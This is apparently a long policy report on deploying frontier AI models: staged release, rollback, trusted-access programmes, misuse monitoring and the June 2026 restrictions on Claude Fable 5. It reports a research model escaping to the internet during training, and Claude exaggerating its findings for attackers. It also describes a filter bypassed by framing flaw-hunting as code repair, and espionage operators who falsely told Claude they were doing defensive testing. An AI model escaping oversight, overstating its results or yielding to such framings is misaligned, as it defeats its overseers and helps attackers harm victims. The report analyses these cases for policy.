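Because its tests will miss some problems, a developer can also release a model to a small group first. This can catch common failures but will often miss rare ones, because the developer observes too little use. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one session out of 10,000. If employees run 10,000 independent sessions, they have a 63% chance of seeing the problem, and they would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. A public service with 100 million sessions would produce about 10,000 cases.

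The first people to use a model in a staged release are also unusual, because they are employees and selected partners with honest purposes. They may well discover that the model ignores its instructions, but they are unlikely to discover how a poisoner would use it. Staged release therefore provides much better evidence about accidents than about misuse. Developers can narrow this gap by paying people to attack the model during the early stages. OpenAI says that outside parties test its most capable models and their protections against misuse.

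### Withdrawing or narrowing access

In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, describe what a developer can do if a released model turns out to be dangerous. They draw on how security teams respond to intrusions. A developer can cut off certain users, limit how often people use the model, switch off a feature, ban certain uses or, as a last resort, shut the model down. They advise developers to prepare these measures in advance, keep control over access, and make sure business customers have agreed to them. The paper excludes open-weight models, for which such measures are largely unenforceable.

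Most of these corrections are targeted restrictions. For example, if a new tool causes the problem, the developer can disconnect it and keep the model available. Such corrections make it more reasonable to release a model on imperfect evidence, but only if the developer notices problems quickly and can act on them.

Developers have a mixed record on how quickly they can correct a released model. OpenAI tried to reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy by changing the model's standing instructions on the Sunday after the release. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It could do this because it still had a working older version. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI now has a system for research models, called Control Room, that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt.

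Those 35 seconds don't include the time before someone gives the instruction. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that on 20 September the company detected the escape within minutes but let the training run continue for another two hours, until staff intervened. No court has tested the claim. If it is right, most of the delay came from deciding to stop the run. OpenAI's monitors now pause the work automatically when a research model reaches the internet. Automation suits that case because the trigger is clear. GPT-4o's flattery had no clear trigger, and it took a weekend of complaints and reviews to establish that something was wrong.

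Withdrawing a model also doesn't retract information it has already released. OpenAI quickly closed the submission that its long-horizon model had posted on GitHub, but other contestants had seen it, and six later record entries cited it. In that case the information was a harmless training technique.

### How long a test result lasts

A reassuring result lasts until people can get enough more out of the model to reach the threshold. If that gain is steady, the time can be estimated:

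t = d × log₂(T ÷ m)

Here m is the ability that testers measured, T is the threshold, and d is the time it takes for the ability people can get from the same model to double. Suppose a model can complete attacks a quarter as long as the threshold. It would reach the threshold after two doublings, so if d is eight months, the evaluation result stays valid for 16 months. If the model starts at 80% of the threshold, the result lasts about two and a half months. AISI's estimate that cyber task lengths double every 4.7 months is probably too short for d, because most of that growth comes from new models. Even if d were 4.7 months, the result for a model that starts at a quarter of the threshold would last more than nine months.

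The formula fails when progress comes in jumps. A scaffold that quadruples what the model can do would end the 16-month result on the day someone published it. A fixed interval is therefore useful only as a backstop, and certain events should end a result's validity at once:

| Event | Results that no longer hold | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The developer adds a tool or connects the model to new systems | Tests without that access | Test again before offering it |
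| Outsiders publish a scaffold that beats the testers' best score | Claims to have ruled out the ability | Repeat the closest tests with the new scaffold |
| Customers can buy more computing time per task | Scores at the old budget | Test at the new limit or keep the old one |
| The developer retrains the model or changes its filter or standing instructions | Tests of behaviour and filter error rates | Run a broad set of quick tests, then thorough ones where scores move |
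| Users run longer sessions than the testers did | Tests of single answers and short tasks | Extend the tests to the new length |
| An incident occurs that the tests implied was very unlikely | Possibly all tests of that behaviour | Narrow access first, then rebuild the tests |

A developer cannot assume that an evaluation result for one model applies to its next model. OpenAI acknowledges that evidence sufficient to justify confidence in one generation may be insufficient for the next.

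## Programmes that give verified users more access

A request for help breaking into a bank's network looks the same whether it comes from the bank's own security tester or a criminal, so a filter has to block both or allow both. Trusted-access programmes try to solve this by checking the users, which works only as well as the developer can judge whom to trust.

### How a developer checks its users

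Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the company's current rules for verifying users. An individual provides a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants describe their security work and how they will use the model.

Offensive work requires more proof. A company's in-house team must name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide evidence of its work, such as professional certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

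The developer must also make sure that the person using an account is still the person it approved. Anthropic requires organisations to use multi-factor authentication and frequently replace the keys that let software use the model. Higher tiers also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls. Organisations themselves attest that they follow these measures, although Anthropic's software enforces some of the rules on keys.

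Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also remove users who build a service for customers on this access without separate approval. Revoking access prevents future use, but the user keeps any attack program they already have.

The process can be quick for an honest user. Sebastian van de Meer (2026) describes in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* how a classifier stopped Claude Opus 5.5 during his work on 26 September and a weaker model took over. He applied and completed the process the same day. He also points out that the classifiers check files and search results as well as the user's own words, so a user may not see what triggered them.

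### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began its programme on 5 February 2026, the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" cybersecurity rating. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the programme as a pilot. Individuals who verified their identity through an automated process met fewer obstacles in security work, and a limited set of organisations got more permissive models.

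On 14 April OpenAI announced that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less security work. The new model can help users analyse software for flaws or malicious behaviour without its source code. OpenAI offered it only in the highest tiers, starting with vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

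GPT-5.4-Cyber is a fine-tuned version of GPT-5.4, so tests of the public model would not establish what it does. OpenAI accepts that such models need more restrictive deployment. It also warned that it might limit access where it keeps no record of use, or where customers reach the model through another company's platform and OpenAI can't easily see who they are or what they want.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of the next permissive model on 7 May, two weeks after GPT-5.5's release. In April, OpenAI had written that it expected versions of its existing safeguards to be sufficient for upcoming, more powerful models, but not for deliberately permissive ones. By August, it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra.

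OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* describes how vetted companies and security practitioners who do dual-use work can get access to its most capable models. Applicants provide additional identification and information about their professional use, and OpenAI's other cyber safeguards remain in place. The arrangement therefore restricts one set of functions while everyone else can still use the model.

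### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started with a much shorter list of users. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and, instead of selling it generally, gave it to partners in its Project Glasswing programme. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

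The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, by connecting to it. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The maintainers fixed both flaws.

A flaw that one partner finds may also affect companies outside the programme. Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reports that on 18 May Anthropic changed its position and let participants share information about threats with others who might be exposed.

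Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the programme added about 150 organisations on 2 June to the original 50 or so. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the new members included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. The article also cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received access.

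### How much the access achieved

Anthropic reported in October that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July. Its own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) adds that more than 33,000 of these flaws were rated critical or high severity.

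According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times greater because the partners' figures come from only 33 reports. The programme has about 200 organisations, so a multiplier of five or six would be reasonable if those that did not report had found as many flaws, on average, as those that did. But the partners with the most to report may have been the most willing to respond, and many of the others had joined only in June. Partners also classified their findings differently.

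Finding a flaw improves security only once someone fixes it. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, over 9,300 patches have been released so far, about 7% of the reported flaws. The real share is probably higher, since fewer than half of the organisations disclosed how many flaws they had patched. Repairs were often still under way, but the partners were apparently finding flaws much faster than they could fix them.

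These totals also don't show how much of the benefit came from access to Mythos itself. To estimate that, Anthropic would need to know how many of the same flaws the partners would have found with a public model or their existing tools. Several partners said Mythos had saved them months or years of work. This is some evidence of a large gain, but it comes from the partners' own accounts rather than a comparison with those alternatives.

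### Wide access or a head start

OpenAI argues for giving access to as many legitimate defenders as it can verify. It wrote in April that safeguards could not wait for a single future threshold, because attackers were already experimenting with AI, and better software and more computing time kept drawing stronger abilities out of existing models. OpenAI thinks it is neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, so it wants to replace individual decisions with objective criteria and automated checks. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the general rule that access should increase with trust, validation and safeguards.

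Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's move as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who may use the most sensitive capabilities, and contrasts it with Anthropic's approach.

Anthropic wanted to give a small group time to repair important software before attackers got a similar model. It also wrote on 2 June that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for a general release, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with filters that were strong in large part because they also blocked legitimate work.

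The disagreement partly reflected the models each company was offering. Mythos Preview had just become the first model to complete AISI's simulated network attack, while OpenAI was loosening the refusals on a version of a model it already sold. A company could favour wide access to the weaker model and narrow access to the stronger one without contradicting itself.

A short list also protects people who aren't on it. If the maintainers of an operating system repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people Anthropic would never have admitted. But a regional hospital's own staff or contractors have to investigate a break-in there or correct the settings on its network, and OpenAI's argument is stronger for their work.

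Anthropic's head start could only be temporary. AISI estimated in July that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks. Anthropic opened Mythos models to many more defenders six months after Glasswing began. If it had waited much longer, those defenders might not have had the model by the time attackers could download a similar one.

### Anthropic's three tiers

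Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on 6 October, merged Glasswing with the original version of the Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted teams weaker safeguards on less capable models. Approved users of the new programme can apply for one of three tiers, each of which includes Mythos models:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Most users per organisation | Target for a decision |
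|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Also authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though demand has caused delays |
| Specialized Access | Also testing critical systems such as power grids and flight systems | Organisations | 25 | None |

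Anthropic reviews applicants for Specialized Access together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move to that tier without a new review for the models they already use. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier. Filters still block some actions in the Red Team tier, including deploying ransomware.

### What Anthropic's test of the tiers found

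Before launch, Anthropic measured how much offensive work each level of access would allow. It used CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges that test whether a model can plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each challenge five times with the safeguards set for each level, which gave 50 attempts per level:

| Access | Attempts that the safeguards blocked | Successful attempts |
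|---|---|---|
| General public | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point in the attempt | 4 (8%) |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 (68%) |
| No safeguards | Not applicable | 67.6% |

The test is unusual because it varies access to the same model, so the differences come mainly from the safeguards. ETV Bharat treats the last row as representing Specialized Access. A success rate of 67.6% is impossible with 50 pass-or-fail attempts, so Anthropic must have used a different number of attempts or a different scoring method.

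Opus 5.5 did as well with the Red Team safeguards as with none, so for tasks like these the filter gives no measurable protection at that level. Anthropic has to rely on vetting, account security and whatever it notices afterwards to stop malicious users from exploiting the model's full offensive ability. The remaining blocks on ransomware and high-risk systems may still work, but these ten challenges did not trigger them.

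Under Defense Access, the filter still cut the success rate by almost 90%, and every attempt it didn't block succeeded. If misusers in both tiers each made the same number of attempts at tasks like these, those in the Red Team tier would succeed about 8.5 times as often. For both tiers to have the same expected number of successful operations, Red Team vetting would have to let in only one misuser for every eight or nine who got into the Defense tier. That ratio is very rough because it is based on only four successes. The uncertainty in the Defense figure alone could put it anywhere from about 4 to 30.

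Someone with Defense Access could also try again after a block. At 8% per attempt, 20 independent attempts would give an 81% chance of at least one success. The true chance could be much lower if all four successes came from one easy challenge, and the developer ought to notice so many blocks. "Blocked at some point" also doesn't specify how much of the operation the model had completed before the block.

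Ten challenges are a small sample. If the 50 attempts were independent, the true block rate under Red Team Access could still be as high as about 6%, even though no attempts were blocked. But attempts at the same challenge tend to have similar results, and if only the ten challenges count as independent, the upper limit rises to 26%. ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* notes that this was Anthropic's own evaluation, not an independent audit, and that the results don't guarantee any success rate on real systems.

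The test covered Opus 5.5, but every tier also includes the Mythos family. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* calls those models Anthropic's most capable in cybersecurity, so someone who got past the vetting and intended misuse might succeed more often with them than with Opus 5.5. Approved users will also get future models, and Anthropic would have to repeat the test on each new model to know what the tiers still prevent.

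The test also did not measure how often the safeguards wrongly block permitted work. A Defense filter that blocked every request would have scored better on this test, even though it would have been useless. Anthropic acknowledges that approved users may still have allowed work refused or blocked. To judge whether the middle setting is a good compromise, outsiders would need a matching set of legitimate tasks, such as analysing malware after a break-in, and the share of them that each tier completes.

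### Who is left out

Independent researchers, open-source maintainers and people who earn rewards for reporting flaws can apply for Defense Access but not for the upper tiers. Because this rule depends on the type of organisation rather than the danger the individual poses, it excludes some skilled people who test systems with the owner's permission but work alone. Anthropic's reason is practical, since a company can supervise its testers and control their computers, while a person working alone can't easily prove that they have similar safeguards.

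Small testing firms face a similar problem. A firm can apply for Red Team Access if it has an industry accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. Without either, it must be at least a year old and employ at least two certified testers, among other conditions. A careful new firm may have to wait, although it can use Defense Access if it qualifies.

Other exclusions depend on how customers buy the service. The programme isn't available on Anthropic's free plan, and it requires most participants to let the company keep their data. It also initially excluded most customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, because Bedrock doesn't yet let Anthropic's staff review safety flags.

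A developer can help people outside the programme by giving them the model's results without letting them direct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, where a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack. Since August, business customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but cannot prompt the model to write an exploit.

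This restricts use more precisely than vetting alone because it limits what even a dishonest customer can ask for. The protection is incomplete because a list of unpatched flaws is also valuable to an attacker. Anthropic intends the product for code that the customer owns, so its safety depends on whether customers submit only code they own.

Security firms can offer a similar service if they get separate approval. Their staff use Claude and review the findings, and clients never prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let outside customers prompt the model with the weaker safeguards.

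### Verification for biologists

Liu reports in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that Anthropic announced an equivalent programme for biology, the Life Sciences Verification Program, with those two models. Vetted people whose work the life-science restrictions affect can use Mythos 5.1 with more permissive safeguards. Approval in one field doesn't carry over to another, so Anthropic can loosen restrictions on one capability without loosening the others. A verified security team, for example, still faces the ordinary biology filter.

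The checks are harder to design in biology than in cybersecurity. The owner of a computer system can authorise an attack on it, and a tester can point to public credit for flaws they have reported. A virologist can show proof of a degree and a job, but nobody can consent for the people a pathogen might infect. The developer therefore has to rely more on the laboratory's own oversight, which varies in quality, as BioTIER warned.

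A mistaken approval could also do much more harm, because the people who pass vetting tend to be those most able to carry out a harmful project. Anthropic's published tier results cover only cyber operations, so they provide no estimate of how much dangerous help a vetted biologist could get. The American DNA screening policy at least adds a separate check before the biologist can obtain materials.

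### What an identity check cannot show

OpenAI writes that its additional checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A passport and a certificate can confirm who a user is and that they passed an exam, but not how they will use the model later. An honest employee may later take a bribe or fall out with the company, and a tester with permission to attack one network can use the model to attack another.

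Identity checks still deter some people. Criminals who have to upload a passport and take a selfie leave evidence for investigators, and many would rather use a model without these checks. The deterrent is weakest against governments, which can issue real documents and set up real companies. An intelligence service could register a testing firm, hire two certified testers, find a client and apply for access after a year.

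Approval also often covers people the developer has never checked. On one of Anthropic's business plans, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, and administrators can add colleagues without a new application. In the upper tiers, administrators can add only members of the team named in the application. Even then, a colleague outside the team can borrow a login or ask an approved user to run a request.

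A stolen account defeats the check completely, because the thief inherits the owner's good record. The risk grows with the number of users. If attackers take over one approved account in 1,000 each year, a team of 25 has about a 2.5% chance of losing at least one account in a year, a team of 75 has about a 7% chance, and a company that gives access to 5,000 employees is almost certain to lose one.

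Limits on users therefore matter most where the filters are weakest. In Anthropic's test, the filters would still have blocked a thief using a Defense account in 46 of the 50 attempts, but would not have blocked one using a Red Team account in any. Phishing-resistant logins make accounts harder to steal, and keys that expire within a week limit how long a thief can use them. If a thief still gets in, the developer has an honest user's identity on file and can detect the theft only from the account's activity.

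## What monitoring of live use has found

After a developer gives someone access to a model, the best evidence of their intentions is how they use it. Testing before release can estimate what someone misusing the model could achieve, but not how many people will try, what they will attempt or whether they will succeed.

### How providers look for misuse

The search usually starts with classifiers like those that block requests. A single flag is weak evidence, so the provider then looks for patterns across many requests and accounts. Investigators read the suspicious conversations, work out what the user was doing and ban the accounts involved. They also use the case to train new detectors.

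Automated detection is easiest when the provider knows exactly what to look for. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent the American clearing house 15,079 reports of suspected child sexual abuse or exploitation (Anthropic, 2026). About 84% came from matching uploads against the digital fingerprints of known images. There is no comparable set of fingerprints for detecting the use of a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

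Providers therefore also rely on outsiders. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and public sources among its investigators' sources of leads. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian-speaking user who was producing daily propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. A request to write up the news is hard to recognise as misuse without knowing who is behind it, and Anthropic identified the operation only after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. Anthropic then built automated detection for similar cases.

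Even good monitoring covers only the provider's own service. Providers can't see what people do with downloaded models, and Anthropic acknowledges that it loses sight of an influence operation once the operation goes live.

### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

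People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from surveying a network to attacking it. Between those decisions, Claude looked for flaws, exploited them, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to the spies. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. Many of the individual tasks would have looked normal in a real test, so a filter that judged one request at a time had little evidence of misuse. The group was eventually detected because its attack was sustained. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them. It didn't publish the campaign's start date, so outsiders can't calculate how long it went undetected.

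Outsiders can't check much else either. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, mentions researchers who urged caution because there had been little independent validation. Anthropic's report named no victims and included none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other security teams use to confirm an attack. The 80 to 90% estimate also rests on Anthropic's analysis of its own records. It is easier to accept that the group misused Claude than to accept the precise degree of autonomy Anthropic reported. Anthropic's claim of a fundamental shift in hacking largely depends on that degree of autonomy.

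Anthropic also reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings, which weakens the claim. It said it had obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. A capability evaluation might have found the same weakness, but the campaign showed that attackers could work around it well enough to get into some real networks.

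The company has since shared more technical evidence. Its September 2026 report includes traces for several operations. The report also notes that Microsoft had separately described one of the methods in July, which partly corroborates the company's account because Microsoft could observe the attacks independently.

### What the 2026 reports describe

Anthropic's September report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These are five of them:

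| Who used Claude | What they used it for | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian-speaking espionage group | Phishing, maintaining malware and sorting stolen data | More than 20 organisations targeted |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Finding software flaws and attempting break-ins | About 50 organisations targeted |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Searching for exposed passwords and stealing data for extortion | Data on about 200 client organisations taken through one supplier |
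| One French-speaking hacktivist | Breaking into political parties, media and their suppliers | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| A French advertising agency | Writing and slanting political news | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites |

Anthropic's main conclusion about the cyber cases is that attacks now take less work. The methods were mostly familiar, but one person could run a campaign that would previously have needed a team. In a more novel case, Google reports the first attacker it has seen with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. Such an exploit attacks a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that by discovering the exploit early.

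Google also sees more than a company that monitors only its own model's traffic. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, as well as activity on Google's Gemini models. An investigator called in after a break-in can find signs of AI use even if the attacker used another company's model or a downloaded one.

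OpenAI's reports mostly concern fraud and propaganda. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a fake dating agency, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted men in Indonesia. The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify these figures. Another group impersonated lawyers to defraud people who had already lost money to scams, and used ChatGPT most often to translate messages. A provider cannot reasonably block translation, so it can stop such a group only by recognising the operation behind the requests.

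Many of the propaganda campaigns reached hardly anyone. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that posted about American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI put them in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation spreads. In October it gave a Russian operation in Latin America the second-highest rating, the first operation it had placed at that level. The rating doesn't measure how much the model contributed, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior.

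### Harm before and after a ban

A ban often comes too late to prevent the first harm. At one software company, ShinyHunters affiliates were stealing data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. For about three weeks, they also used access to Claude stolen from one victim to attack others. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen access.

Bans may also send people to other tools rather than stop them. In OpenAI's February report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and used AI models running on the operators' own computers.

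Anthropic reports that only one of its misuse cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved the Claude Fable or Mythos models. Strong safeguards and careful vetting could explain this, but so could attackers finding the cheaper models good enough, or Anthropic missing some misuse of the stronger ones. There had also been much less use to monitor, because Fable 5 had gone on sale only in June and few organisations had Mythos.

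### Which misusers are most dangerous

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account from 0 to 100 on the threat the user posed, how much the model could help and the actual or potential harm.

About 67% of these users sought help with developing malware, while only 6.5% used the model to move between machines inside a network they had broken into. The second group had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832 users. Users' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their score. The number of different techniques they used was also a poor indicator of risk. GTG-1002 received the maximum score but used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts.

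This is useful evidence for basing restrictions on how people use a model. If users' skill is a poor predictor of how much harm they will do with the model, a rule that admits or excludes people by expertise will miss much of the danger. A rule about activity inside live networks would address the danger more directly, although authorised testers do the same work and would still need a way to get access. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic has expanded its detectors to look for the behaviour of the highest-risk users. However, the scores are partly Anthropic's own judgements, and Claude graded users' technical skill.

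The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned, chosen because investigators knew enough about them to classify what they did, so the percentages may not hold for cyber misusers in general.

### Why bans don't give a rate of misuse

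Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). It banned 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, an almost eightfold increase.

These numbers are very weak evidence about dangerous use. Anthropic bans accounts for harmful requests, but also for breaking its commercial terms or using Claude from an unsupported country, and it doesn't break down the total by reason. One person can also open many accounts. The increase could reflect more misuse, more users, more automated sign-ups or stricter enforcement. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of users, so nobody outside the company can compute the share of accounts it banned or the share that belonged to misusers.

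OpenAI's published figures don't show how common misuse is either. Its June report gives no number of accounts for either Chinese group. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* cites more than 40 networks disrupted since reporting began in 2024, but a network can be a few accounts or a large organisation. The article also repeats OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT helps identify more scams than it helps carry out, which compares two uses without showing how common either is. Google says it disabled accounts linked to malicious activity, but this doesn't give a rate without the number of accounts disabled and the total number of users.

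Appeals provide some evidence of wrongful bans. Users filed 398,000 appeals with Anthropic in the first half of 2026, and the company overturned the ban in 42,000 cases, or about 11%. In the second half of 2024 it overturned about 4%. If people who didn't appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, the 2026 bans would include about 1.2 million mistakes. The real number is probably much lower, since someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal. But some honest users won't have appealed either, so 42,000 is probably too low.

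### Stored data and privacy

To find a campaign spread over days or weeks, a provider has to keep records of what users asked and what the model answered. Some customers don't want these records kept. A law firm may have promised its clients confidentiality, and a security company's conversations may describe flaws that nobody has fixed. Providers offer some businesses zero data retention, which means they don't store the customer's conversations. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators can't piece together later what happened.

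Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI may therefore limit such customers' access to its more permissive models. The limit is broad in that it applies to honest customers with good reasons for confidentiality as well as to those with something to hide.

Anthropic's verification programme for security professionals also requires data retention. In October, Help Net Security reported that the company planned to introduce Enterprise Frontier Safeguards later in the autumn, which would let eligible companies store the data in cloud systems they control while Anthropic kept its safeguards against misuse. Until then, organisations already approved to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 with zero retention could join the verification programme and keep zero retention.

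That exception is risky for Red Team Access because its filters blocked none of the attempts in Anthropic's own test. Without stored records, Anthropic is much less likely to notice misuse afterwards.

Keeping the data in the customer's cloud would be a reasonable compromise if the provider's detectors can search it and investigators can see enough to judge an alarm. It would protect confidential material from a break-in at the provider, and an honest customer whose account was stolen would have good reason to cooperate. It would work less well with a dishonest customer, who might be able to delete or withhold the evidence. Investigators might also find it harder to connect related activity across customers' accounts.

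### Whether the records supply base rates

Whether a filter is better than a total ban depends on how many users are malicious, and the public record doesn't contain that number. Suppose a provider finds 800 misusers. If it catches half of all misusers, there are 1,600 in total, but if it catches one in twenty, there are 16,000. The break-even point between a filter and a ban would differ tenfold between the two cases.

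A provider could estimate how many operations it misses by comparing two independent ways of finding them. In an invented example, its detectors find 200 operations and outside investigators find 50, with 20 on both lists. The detectors therefore caught 40% of the operations the investigators found. If they caught the same share of all operations, the total would be about 500. The estimate will be too low if both methods tend to find the same conspicuous operations. Providers already receive outside tips, but they don't publish how many of the reported operations they had also found themselves.

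Another approach is to estimate how many users are malicious by reviewing a random sample, flagged or not. If 100 in every million were malicious, a sample of 10,000 would contain one on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none. A more precise estimate requires a larger sample, so a person or an automated system would have to read more private conversations. Finding about 100 malicious users would mean examining a million people, nearly all of them innocent, and a careful attacker might still look innocent to the reviewer.

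For fraud and ordinary cybercrime, a provider may still be able to use its internal records to decide which uses to block, because there are many cases and the provider can learn from its mistakes. Biological attacks are so rare that monitoring may never find enough of them to estimate a rate, and a single missed case could do more harm than all the others combined.

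## The June 2026 restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the US government forced one frontier model offline and delayed the public release of another. Anthropic and OpenAI had tested the two models and published some of the results, so outsiders can compare the restrictions with at least part of the evidence.

### The June executive order

On 2 June, a week before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced AI models before release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models had reached it and were therefore "covered frontier models".

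A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Participation was voluntary, and the order barred interpreting this part as authorizing mandatory licensing.

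The arrangement resembles the capability thresholds in developers' own frameworks, except that the government runs the test and keeps it secret. It was not due until 1 August, so officials did not need to have any of it ready when they dealt with Fable 5.

### How Fable 5 went offline

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strict filters. It released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

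Two days later, on Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and hosts its models. Its researchers had got past Fable 5's filter by presenting a search for security flaws as ordinary code repair. The model found several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

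Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a company source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

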